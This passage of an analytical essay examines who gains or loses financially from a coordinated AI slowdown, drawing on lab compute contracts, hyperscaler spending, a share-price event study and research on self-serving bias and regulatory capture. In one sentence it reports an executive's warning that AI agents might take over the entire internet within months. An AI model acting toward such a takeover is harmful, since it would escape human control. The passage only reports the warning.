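A earns more by keeping its pace whatever B does: 10 instead of 3 if B also keeps going, and 22 instead of 15 if B slows. The same is true for B, so both keep going and earn 10 each, although they could earn 15 each by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable agreement or a law could solve it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking a similar position, that pacing is a matter for the whole industry.

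Slowing together might also shrink the market, however, which could erase the gain. If each laboratory's revenue fell by more than 6.25, or an eighth, both would be worse off than if they had kept going. Without the uncancellable contracts, each would save 15 rather than 5, and slowing together would leave both better off until revenue had fallen by more than a third. Compute commitments therefore weaken a laboratory's financial interest in a slowdown, even when its rivals must slow down too.

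Anthropic can still cancel much of the compute it buys. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. Anthropic says it pays significantly more for this capacity than for comparable compute under long contracts. A contract it signed with SpaceX in May was worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (cited in Willison, 2026).

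If Anthropic slowed its research today, it could first drop its short-term compute, which is its most expensive. But it plans to replace that compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open. Each replacement lowers its costs but leaves it less free to slow down, so a slowdown in 2028 could save it less than the same slowdown would now.

The assumption that a laboratory would lose 30% of its customers by slowing alone is only a guess, and 2026 provides mixed evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter with competitive new models, steep price cuts and more attention to AI agents, while Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's models had a rough patch relative to its competitors'. OpenAI's success may have slowed Anthropic's growth, but Anthropic's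 revenue still rose by 47% that quarter, almost exactly as fast as OpenAI's. A laboratory that fell behind for a year or two would probably suffer more.

The laboratories have more to gain or lose if AI systems soon do much of the work of building their successors. Mowshowitz reads automating AI development as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A laboratory that kept going while the other slowed might then gain a lead that the other could never close, which is worth far more than one year's profit of 22. Each would have more reason to cheat on an agreement and to fear that the other would cheat, so an agreement would need better inspection.

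The example also leaves out every company except A and B. Michael Burry's argument that a slowdown protects the leading firms is sound if the rules also bind their challengers, because every company would then roughly keep its position. If only the leaders slow down, challengers can catch up and undercut them. A company that trails the leaders also has less to gain from a joint slowdown than the table suggests, because its position would become harder to change. Meta is arguably such a company, which may be part of why Zuckerberg dislikes coordination even though it might save Meta money.

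Finally, the payoffs omit the harm from an accident. If a catastrophe caused by one laboratory's model would ruin both laboratories, counting that harm makes slowing together more attractive. It makes slowing alone more attractive too, though by less, because a laboratory that slows makes its own models safer but is still exposed to accidents from its rival's.

### When laboratories want something different from Nvidia

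When laboratories slow down together, the money they save is revenue their suppliers lose. In the example, A and B each pay 5 less for compute, and without the uncancellable contracts each would pay 15 less. The laboratories could accept some lost revenue in exchange for this saving, but a chip supplier would lose revenue without getting the saving. Amodei's call for pacing and Huang's call for speed could therefore both suit their own companies, although that doesn't establish why either man made his.

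Existing contracts postpone this conflict. When Anthropic signs for capacity that doesn't exist yet, somebody has to buy chips to provide it. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) found that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun. Other companies finance those sites and rely on Anthropic's promise to pay. In a slowdown, chip suppliers could continue to fill the sites for a while, but they would lose the contracts that laboratories would otherwise have signed next.

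The same contracts bring a laboratory's interests closer to Nvidia's. Once Anthropic has committed to paying for compute in 2029, it wants enough demand that year to use what it bought. It could meet some of that demand with existing models, so a slowdown that left customers eager to use those models would suit it much better than one that made them lose interest in AI.

Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC also own shares in Anthropic, having bought the $26 billion of stock it sold privately in November. They would share in the gain if a slower pace made Anthropic more profitable, but Nvidia's part of that gain would be small compared with the chip sales it lost.

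### OpenAI depends more on new money

Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic took in $17 billion and made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue, but before adjustments, which remove items such as stock-based pay, it had an operating loss of $567 million. These figures somewhat exaggerate the revenue gap because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

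OpenAI is planning for very fast growth. In a presentation prepared in July, it projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from roughly $36 billion in 2026, or about 77% growth a year. It expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and to use $278 billion more cash than it generated, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In February, OpenAI had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, though that may have covered fewer kinds of spending.

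These are projections, and OpenAI can revise them more easily than Anthropic can revise signed contracts. OpenAI may already need to revise them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

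A joint slowdown that cut research spending could shrink OpenAI's losses considerably but also make the remaining losses harder to finance. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), which is about as much as its adjusted loss for one quarter. Its $1.25 trillion valuation is 25 times its annualized revenue, and investors pay such a price only if they expect much more revenue later. If investors lost enthusiasm, Anthropic could live on its savings for a couple of years, but OpenAI, which has put off its IPO, would have to cut its plans or find other lenders much sooner.

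If the pace slowed, OpenAI's partners would bear part of the damage. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reported that Oracle sold stock and bonds in November, and arranged financing from its own suppliers, so that it could deliver data centers to OpenAI. If OpenAI needed less capacity, Oracle would still have to repay its bondholders. It would also struggle to find another tenant of that size, so OpenAI might be able to negotiate easier terms.

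### Hyperscalers could save by building less

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

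In the third quarter, three of the four companies had negative *free cash flow*, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their operations brought in (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*).

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Growth of cloud revenue in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
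| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | 48% (Azure, its main cloud service) |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | Earns mainly from advertising |

Amazon's free cash flow was −$42.4 billion in the twelve months to September, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. The industry expects the four companies' combined capital spending to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027. S&P Global Ratings forecasts that free cash flow for a group made up of these four, Oracle and SpaceX will be negative in 2026 and 2027 and may not recover until 2029.

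A fast-growing cloud business can earn a profit and still have negative free cash flow, because rent arrives long after the capital spending. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, and Google's made $11.1 billion. Cloud companies can also reverse a cash shortage quickly by cutting capital spending. If Alphabet had halved its $51.4 billion of capital spending that quarter, it would have had about $16.6 billion left over instead of running $9.1 billion short.

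A cloud company would gain from canceling new capacity only if it saved more than it lost in rent after running costs. Suppose the capacity would cost 40 and bring in 12 a year after running costs for five years if customers rented all of it. Canceling would then save 40 but give up 60, leaving the company 20 worse off. If customers rented only half, the company would give up 30, so canceling would leave it 10 better off. The project breaks even when customers rent two-thirds of the capacity.

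Building less is more profitable for a cloud company when its competitors also build less. If the company's existing data centers earn 60 a year and a general shortage raises that by a tenth, it gains 30 over five years, more than the 20 it loses by canceling a project that customers would have filled. The high price of Anthropic's short-term compute shows how much a shortage can be worth to owners of chips. The laboratories would pay the higher prices, and cloud companies that agreed among themselves to build less would be running a cartel.

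A pacing law would reduce demand for training before it reduced the supply of computing capacity, because data centers already under construction would keep opening. Rents for that capacity could then fall. Cloud companies benefit from less building when capacity is scarce, but a pacing law would hurt them if it left capacity unused, at least until construction slowed as well.

Long contracts protect the hyperscalers from much of this. Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion that customers have contracted to spend with Amazon's cloud business, by Sean's calculation. But Amazon collects the money only as it delivers the capacity, so it has to keep building to be paid. It has also committed to $165 billion of leases that have not yet started. Hyperscalers can most easily cut what they spend on their own models or on capacity for customers they haven't found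 yet.

Microsoft's third quarter gives a small example of how lower spending affects cash. The company invested about $45.2 billion instead of the planned $50 billion because some of the capacity it rents from others arrived late. Azure still grew by 48%, and Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with cash left over. But one quarter is limited evidence, since late chips mostly reduce later revenue, and Microsoft had not chosen to slow down.

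Hyperscalers also own parts of the laboratories that rent from them. In the spring, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $74.2 billion, based on a $380 billion valuation of the whole company (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Even after dilution by new shares, Amazon's stake was probably worth well over $200 billion at that price. If a slowdown reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth, Amazon would lose more than $40 billion on paper, which is more than two quarters of profit from its cloud business. Amazon would gain if investors decided that slower research made Anthropic more profitable. Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers, which gives it another reason to want Anthropic's models to remain competitive.

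Alphabet and Amazon can avoid paying part of Nvidia's margin by using AI chips they design themselves, and a slower pace could help them do this. In a rush, a cloud company takes whatever chips it can get, and many customers have written their software for Nvidia's. With more time, it can improve its own chips and persuade customers to switch, but it must then recover the design costs from fewer sales.

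Alphabet has begun selling its chips, called TPUs, to outside customers, and these sales contributed to the growth of its cloud business. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, beyond its minimum commitment to Google. The more chips Alphabet sells to outside customers, the more it stands to lose from a slowdown, for the same reason as Nvidia. It has already had to tie up cash in unsold TPUs, which contributed to its negative free cash flow.

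Neoclouds have no advertising or software business to make up for lost rent, and Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build their sites. A neocloud with a long contract with a solvent laboratory could survive a slowdown. One that rents out chips for a few months at a time, at today's high prices, would lose income while its loan payments stayed the same.

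## Who did investors think would lose from a slowdown?

Company accounts suggest that a slower pace would cost chip suppliers a lot of revenue and might save cloud companies money. Monday 14 September 2026 was the first day of US trading after Amodei called for pacing and Altman and Musk backed him. A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn, so a sudden change in price is a rough measure of how much they think a piece of news matters to that company.

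Prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the news. Economists use an *event study* to separate the two. They estimate from earlier days how a share usually moves with the wider market, and subtract that usual movement from the share's return on the day of the news. The remainder is called the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*)

Here *R* is the share's return that day and *M* is the market's. *β* measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and *α* is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move. If a share with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.5 falls 4% while the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −4% − (1.5 × −1%) = −2.5%.

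### Chip shares fell while software shares rose

Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reported that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, closed down 0.48% on 14 September, although more of its stocks rose than fell. The table uses the simplest version of the formula, with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1. The closing changes for the software companies come from Choe. The others come from two articles from Chinese financial news outlets, 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (2026) and 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026).

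| | Change at the close | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (30 chip companies) | −5.9% | −5.4% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9% |
| AMD | −4.4% | −3.9% |
| Broadcom | −4.8% | −4.3% |
| Arm (chip designs) | −9.7% | −9.3% |
| Intuit (tax and accounting software) | +5.5% | +6.0% |
| Autodesk (design software) | +7.8% | +8.3% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +13.9% | +14.3% |

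Chip shares usually swing more than the market, so a *β* of 1 is probably too low. With a *β* of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return would be −2.4%, which is still a large loss for one day. Nvidia is also so big that its own fall pulled the index down, which makes its abnormal loss look slightly smaller than it was.

Nvidia's market value fell by $176.6 billion after the call for a slowdown. Less than three weeks earlier, it had risen by $441.5 billion in a day after the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 fiscal year. Investors' reaction to the forecast was about two and a half times as large.

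Several of Nvidia's suppliers fell further than Nvidia did. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, lost more than 7%. In Europe, Aixtron, which also makes equipment, fell 11.2%, and Soitec, which supplies the material that chips are made from, fell 12.6%. ASML, whose machines print circuits onto chips, fell 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The accelerator effect would predict larger falls for equipment makers, because their sales depend on growth in chip production, which a slowdown would cut more sharply than production itself. TSMC, which also makes chips for phones and cars, fell only 1.2%.

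In Asia, where markets had closed before New York opened, South Korea's main share index fell 3.3%, Samsung 4.1% and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia 6.4%, according to 金融界's *三家AI实验室呼吁放缓模型迭代，费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至6%，美股保证金债务遭三重利空围攻* (2026). SK Hynix, which makes memory for AI processors, lost more than 6%. The Japanese investment company SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10.7%. The call for pacing may not have been the main cause of SoftBank's fall, because Altman had also put off OpenAI's IPO that weekend, which delayed a large potential payout for the company.

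### Cloud companies went the other way

Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet fell slightly before the New York market opened, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Roytburg reported that by late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%. The chip index was down almost 6% at the time, close to where it finished.

Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, because they are the largest companies in the S&P 500's communication services sector, which closed up 2.79% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026). The technology sector closed down 1.67%, but it includes both Microsoft and Nvidia, so that figure doesn't show whether Microsoft rose or fell.

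Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that the cloud companies could stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their capital spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it had. Chip suppliers and neoclouds would lose far more than the cloud companies.

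Luria's explanation fits Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta but not Amazon, which planned the most capital spending of the four and so had the most to save. Amazon's shares fell 1.6%, which is small enough to be chance. Its stake in Anthropic could also account for the fall, although Alphabet owns a stake too and its shares rose. Another possible cause is the high price of oil that morning, since Amazon runs a huge delivery business.

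Dan Ives, a technology analyst, doubted that AI spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers would use the time to catch up, and China would not slow down. Z.AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, had raised another $5 billion that weekend. On this view, Meta's shares rose because a slowdown by its rivals might let it catch up, and it would have good reason to keep buying chips.

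The software companies' gains suggest that investors took the possibility of a slowdown seriously. Shares of Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI products would undercut the companies, and slower progress would give them more time to adapt. Cybersecurity companies could benefit even without a slowdown. In his essay, Amodei also warned that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and anyone who believed him would expect companies to spend more on protection. An event study can't fully separate investors' reaction to that warning from their reaction to a possible slowdown.

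### Oil, interest rates and a nervous market

Investors had other reasons to sell on 14 September. Fighting in the Middle East pushed Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, close to $110 a barrel that morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88%. Higher rates make borrowing for data centers more expensive, so they can hurt chip suppliers more than the average company. Subtracting the market's return from chip suppliers' returns doesn't remove that extra harm.

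By the close, however, the bond yield was 4.98%, barely above Friday's 4.96%, and oil had risen only 1%. Changes that small are unlikely to explain a fall of almost 6% in chip shares. Even with a *β* of 3, the market's decline would account for only about 1.4 points of that fall. Expensive oil or higher rates also wouldn't raise Autodesk's shares by 7.8%. The other news makes the size of the reaction uncertain, but it doesn't explain well why some companies rose and others fell.

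Chip shares had also been volatile before the fall on 14 September. In July the chip index fell 21%, and it moved by at least 4% on nearly half of the month's trading days (Fortune, 2026). The typical daily move that month was therefore just under 4%, and the September fall was only about one and a half times as large.

Nvidia's shares had also been falling before Amodei's essay appeared. They lost 8.32% over the five trading days that ended on 14 September, including about 5% before the essay. Some of that earlier decline may have been a reaction to the same debate, since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that week, but investors had also worried for some time that AI shares were overpriced. If the earlier decline had continued at its average pace of 1.3% a day, it would account for more than a third of Nvidia's fall on the Monday.

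On 23 June, when there was no call for pacing, the chip index fell 7.9% and Nvidia 4.1% because investors worried about companies borrowing to pay for AI, according to The Star's *Wall St falls on chip selloff, AI spending fears* (2026). Alphabet fell 1% that day, about 3 points less than Nvidia. On the morning of 14 September, Alphabet rose and did about 5 points better than Nvidia. Part of the gap between chip suppliers and their customers therefore appears in any scare about AI spending, and the September news seems to have widened it.

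### The fall lasted about a week

AI shares steadied that Tuesday, according to WGAU's *AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower* (2026). The Federal Reserve raised interest rates on Wednesday, and on Thursday the S&P 500 had its best day in six weeks as oil prices and bond yields eased (Choe, *U.S. stock market rallied to best day in weeks*, 2026). The Nasdaq reached a record the following Monday. Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, attributed that day's surges in Intel, AMD and Arm shares to optimism about Meta's new AI agent.

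The chip index more than recovered within seven trading days. It had stood at about 11,820 before the call for pacing. On 23 September it was at 12,433, even though it was down 2% that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026).

The recovery doesn't show that a slowdown would be harmless to chip suppliers. Investors may have decided that they had overreacted, or good news about AI products may have outweighed their continuing worry. When news makes a harmful event more likely, the fall in a share's price should roughly equal the increase in probability multiplied by the loss if the event happens, so the price alone can't be used to work out how large a loss investors expected. An abnormal return of −2.9% could mean that investors thought a slowdown would take 30% off Nvidia's value and had become about 10 percentage points more likely, or that it would take off only 6% and had become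 almost 50 points more likely.

Analysts' comments at the time suggest they saw a small chance of a large loss. According to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a significant new risk for the chip industry but did not expect a massive slowdown, because the laboratories had recently started large new infrastructure investments. He added that chip companies would meet expectations only if the buildout went very well. Morgan Stanley said voluntary pacing amounted to a lower forecast of demand for training compute. The research firm Bernstein replied that slowing down was not the same as cutting investment in compute.

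### Two studies with more data

One day's trading is a small sample, but two 2026 papers examine AI news and share prices over much longer periods. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tests whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 containing both an AI term and a risk term, used a statistical model to sort them into topics, and matched the topics to the seven categories in a catalog of AI risks compiled at MIT. Four categories matched well enough for Shen to build a daily measure of news coverage for each. Shen then estimated how each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in each measure, and compared the later returns of the most and least sensitive shares.

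Only the measure labeled "misinformation" had a reliable effect. Shares that rose most with it later earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that rose least, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. The label is misleading because the measure rests on a single topic, which the matching procedure divided almost evenly among three categories, and its peaks mostly coincide with news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that policy is becoming clearer. Companies that invest heavily are more sensitive to it, and investors want extra return for holding their shares because these companies do worse when policy is uncertain.

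If Shen is right, companies that spend heavily have a financial reason to want settled rules, which may matter to them as much as light rules. Shen couldn't test whether investors care about losing control of AI because no topic matched the category for AI system safety. The articles also stop nine months before the call for pacing.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of global use. They combined weekly growth in the amount of text processed, money spent and active users into one index, and called a company "exposed" if its shares tended to rise when the index did. From January 2024 to April 2026, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.60% a week more than shares in the least exposed fifth.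 The gap fell to 0.35% a week when they controlled for the returns of chip shares, so the boom in chips explains only part of it.

They also ran an event study of model releases. Over the five days around a release by a leading laboratory, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other influences reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant, at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had less effect.

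These results suggest that investors expect some companies to gain from more capable models, so news of slower progress should hurt those companies. Exposure extended beyond the AI industry, with retailers the most exposed and health companies among the least. The paper supports the idea that the pace of AI affects share prices, but it can't confirm the split between chip suppliers and cloud companies on 14 September.

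### Why exposure doesn't reveal motive

Nvidia's fall in share price is evidence that its shareholders had something to lose from a slowdown when Huang argued for speed that same week. It isn't evidence of his motive, because the shares would have fallen just as far whether he was protecting sales or sincerely thought the warnings were exaggerated. Share prices also can't directly show how investors thought a slowdown would affect Anthropic and OpenAI, the laboratories that called for pacing, because neither was publicly traded yet.

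Shares in Musk's SpaceX, which rents compute to Anthropic, fell 2% after he agreed with Amodei. This is slight evidence that investors thought a slowdown would hurt SpaceX and that Musk spoke against his financial interest, though the shares might have fallen with other AI stocks whatever he said.

Meta's shares rose on the morning after a weekend of calls for a slowdown, yet Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated one. His stance goes against what investors saw as the company's interest if they bought Meta because a slowdown would let it spend less, but fits that interest well if they bought it for Ives's reason, because a coordinated slowdown would hold Meta back too.

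## What does research show about how money shapes claims about risk?

Share prices show who expected to lose from a slowdown, but not whether the prospect of losing money changes what people believe. Observing executives doesn't show this either, because people's opinions partly determine where they choose to work. Experiments can test it by randomly assigning people a financial stake and checking whether their judgments shift in its favor.

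### People who are given a side start to believe it

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had pairs of business students negotiate a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant at random and gave both students the same 27 pages of testimony and witness reports. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded. Students earned a reward if their guess was close, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

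Plaintiffs still guessed an average of $21,783 more than defendants, a gap equal to about 70% of the $30,560 the judge had awarded. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, and 35% of the pairs had not settled after half an hour.

Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues used the same case in 1995 to find out when the bias enters. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after reading it and guessing the award. The guesses differed by about $18,600 in the first group and about $6,900 in the second. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. Both groups had the same stake by the time they negotiated, so the stake alone can't explain why one settled more often. People who already knew their side seem to have weighed the evidence differently as they read it. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated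 the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019).

Warning people about the bias did not help, because they expected to find it in their opponent and thought themselves immune. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated did help. The gap shrank to $4,676, too small to distinguish from chance, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. Companies do something similar when they list risks for investors, but those lists mostly concern losses to shareholders. An executive who set out the best case against his own view of AI risk would come closer to the exercise that worked.

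Experience offers only limited protection against this bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes it among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, whose negotiators had bargained before. That evidence is weaker than the experiments, since a negotiator may state a one-sided view of fairness without believing it. Earlier research also found that lawyers and law students tend to become overconfident when they represent a client, and Stark and Milyavsky built on it in a study of 468 students at twelve American law schools.

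People can also be swayed by arguments they made for another purpose. *conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by explaining how she can help the client succeed. When she later has to report whether the client is likely to survive, reasons to expect success come to mind more easily than reasons for doubt. The head of an AI company is in much the same position if he spends the morning telling investors how much customers will gain from the next model and the afternoon deciding whether it is safe to release.

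These experiments make self-serving belief a serious explanation for what AI executives say. An arbitrary role and some points toward a grade were enough to shift people's honest predictions within about an hour. Nobody has measured how the effect grows when people have a fortune at stake and study the evidence for years. In real careers, it may also matter whether people meet the evidence before or after they acquire a stake. Amodei worked on AI risk before Anthropic existed, which makes him more like the students who read the file before learning their role, although he formed his current view on pacing while running a laboratory. Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and was probably already selling chips when he first heard each argument about advanced AI.

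### Drugs, smoke and oil

Researchers have compared what companies and independent experts say about risk in several older industries. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a 27% increase would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

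The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of scientific method, and they did somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. Sponsors may therefore shape the published evidence through choices these checks miss, such as which rival drug to compare with, at what dose, and whether to publish a disappointing result. Companies may also pay for trials they already expect to succeed, which would produce part of the gap without any distortion.

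Lundh and colleagues could make this comparison because medicine has thousands of studies that address similar questions and disclose their funding. AI has nothing comparable yet. Each laboratory mostly tests its own models with tests it chooses, so a reassuring result may reflect the model, the test or the tester. The nearest equivalent would be many pairs of tests in which a developer and an outsider check the same model for the same danger. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to evaluators could produce such pairs if both sides publish their results. The drug studies also suggest that checking whether a laboratory followed sound procedures won't be enough without also checking which tests it chose to run.

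In *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the same body of research. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Barnes and Bero also considered each review's quality, topic and date, and whether it was peer-reviewed, but only the tie to industry predicted the conclusion.

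A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show how the industry produced it. Tobacco companies may have changed scientists' minds, or they may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm, then funded and promoted them. Only randomly assigning scientists to tobacco companies could separate these explanations, which isn't done. The study's comparison also required many qualified people with no industry ties. In AI, many of those who know the most about advanced models work for a laboratory, used to, or depend on one for computing capacity. Others may stay away because they already distrust the companies, which makes them an imperfect comparison group.

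The best evidence of what a company believed privately comes from the oil industry. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes examined 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017). About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the papers by company scientists acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Of the advertorials, which were paid advertisements written like newspaper opinion pieces, 12% acknowledged this and 81% expressed doubt. Critics objected that Mobil had placed many of the advertorials before it merged with Exxon in 1999, while the research came mostly from Exxon.

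In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the forecasts that company scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average, the scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, close to what happened. Poor forecasts from ExxonMobil's own scientists therefore can't explain the company's public doubts.

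The finding about ExxonMobil required internal documents and decades of measurements. The public has seen few internal documents from AI companies. ExxonMobil sounded calmer in public than its scientists did, whereas AI labs already describe grave dangers in public. Their documents might show that executives privately worry less than they say, as Michael Burry suspects, or that they worry more.

It will also take a long time for events to show who is right about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the risk by 2030 at 5%, compared with Huang's zero, and no catastrophe happens by then. Huang's view made that outcome certain and the other made it 95% likely, so the evidence favors Huang by a factor of only about 1.05. Researchers would learn far more from forecasts of things they can measure every year, such as the number of attacks by AI agents or the length of the tasks that models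 complete. With enough of these forecasts, they could test whether chip suppliers and laboratories tend to err in the direction that suits their businesses.

### How a company's view becomes a rule

A biased opinion does more damage if officials write it into law. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains why this can happen in a democracy even though companies have few votes. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar a year and gives three companies $100 million each. No citizen will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company can profitably spend millions defending the rule.

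Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a broader definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They count a policy as captured only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, companies can capture policy by weakening rules as well as by strengthening them against competitors.

Wei and colleagues did 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and think tank researchers in the United States and Europe. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

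The interviewees named *agenda-setting* most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company sets the agenda when it influences which problems officials discuss, before anyone drafts a rule. It might hold workshops on one kind of danger and leave out others, or publish a safety policy that legislators then use as a template. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials know less and feel they are losing.

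Direct lobbying, which came up in 13 interviews, includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal submissions. Some companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

In nine interviews, people mentioned companies' control of information. Officials depend on developers to tell them what a model can do and how it was trained, so a developer can influence a rule by withholding information. In seven, they mentioned a related advantage, the status that engineers and famous executives have with politicians. Such influence is hard to remove because regulators who refused to listen to developers would write worse rules.

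Ten interviews dealt with universities. Companies fund laboratories and professorships, and academics who study large models often need a company's computing capacity. A company can benefit without changing anyone's mind by funding researchers who already agree with it, whose work then reaches more people. At a conference on AI ethics, one interviewee asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had.

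Companies also hire officials. A former staffer knows how a law was written and whom to call about it, and officials who hope for such a job may avoid offending a future employer. The interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in 2024, but several expected it to grow once agencies had rules to enforce. Companies also sometimes pay for technical experts to work inside government. These experts can correct real mistakes, and one interviewee said they also make the most extreme regulation less likely.

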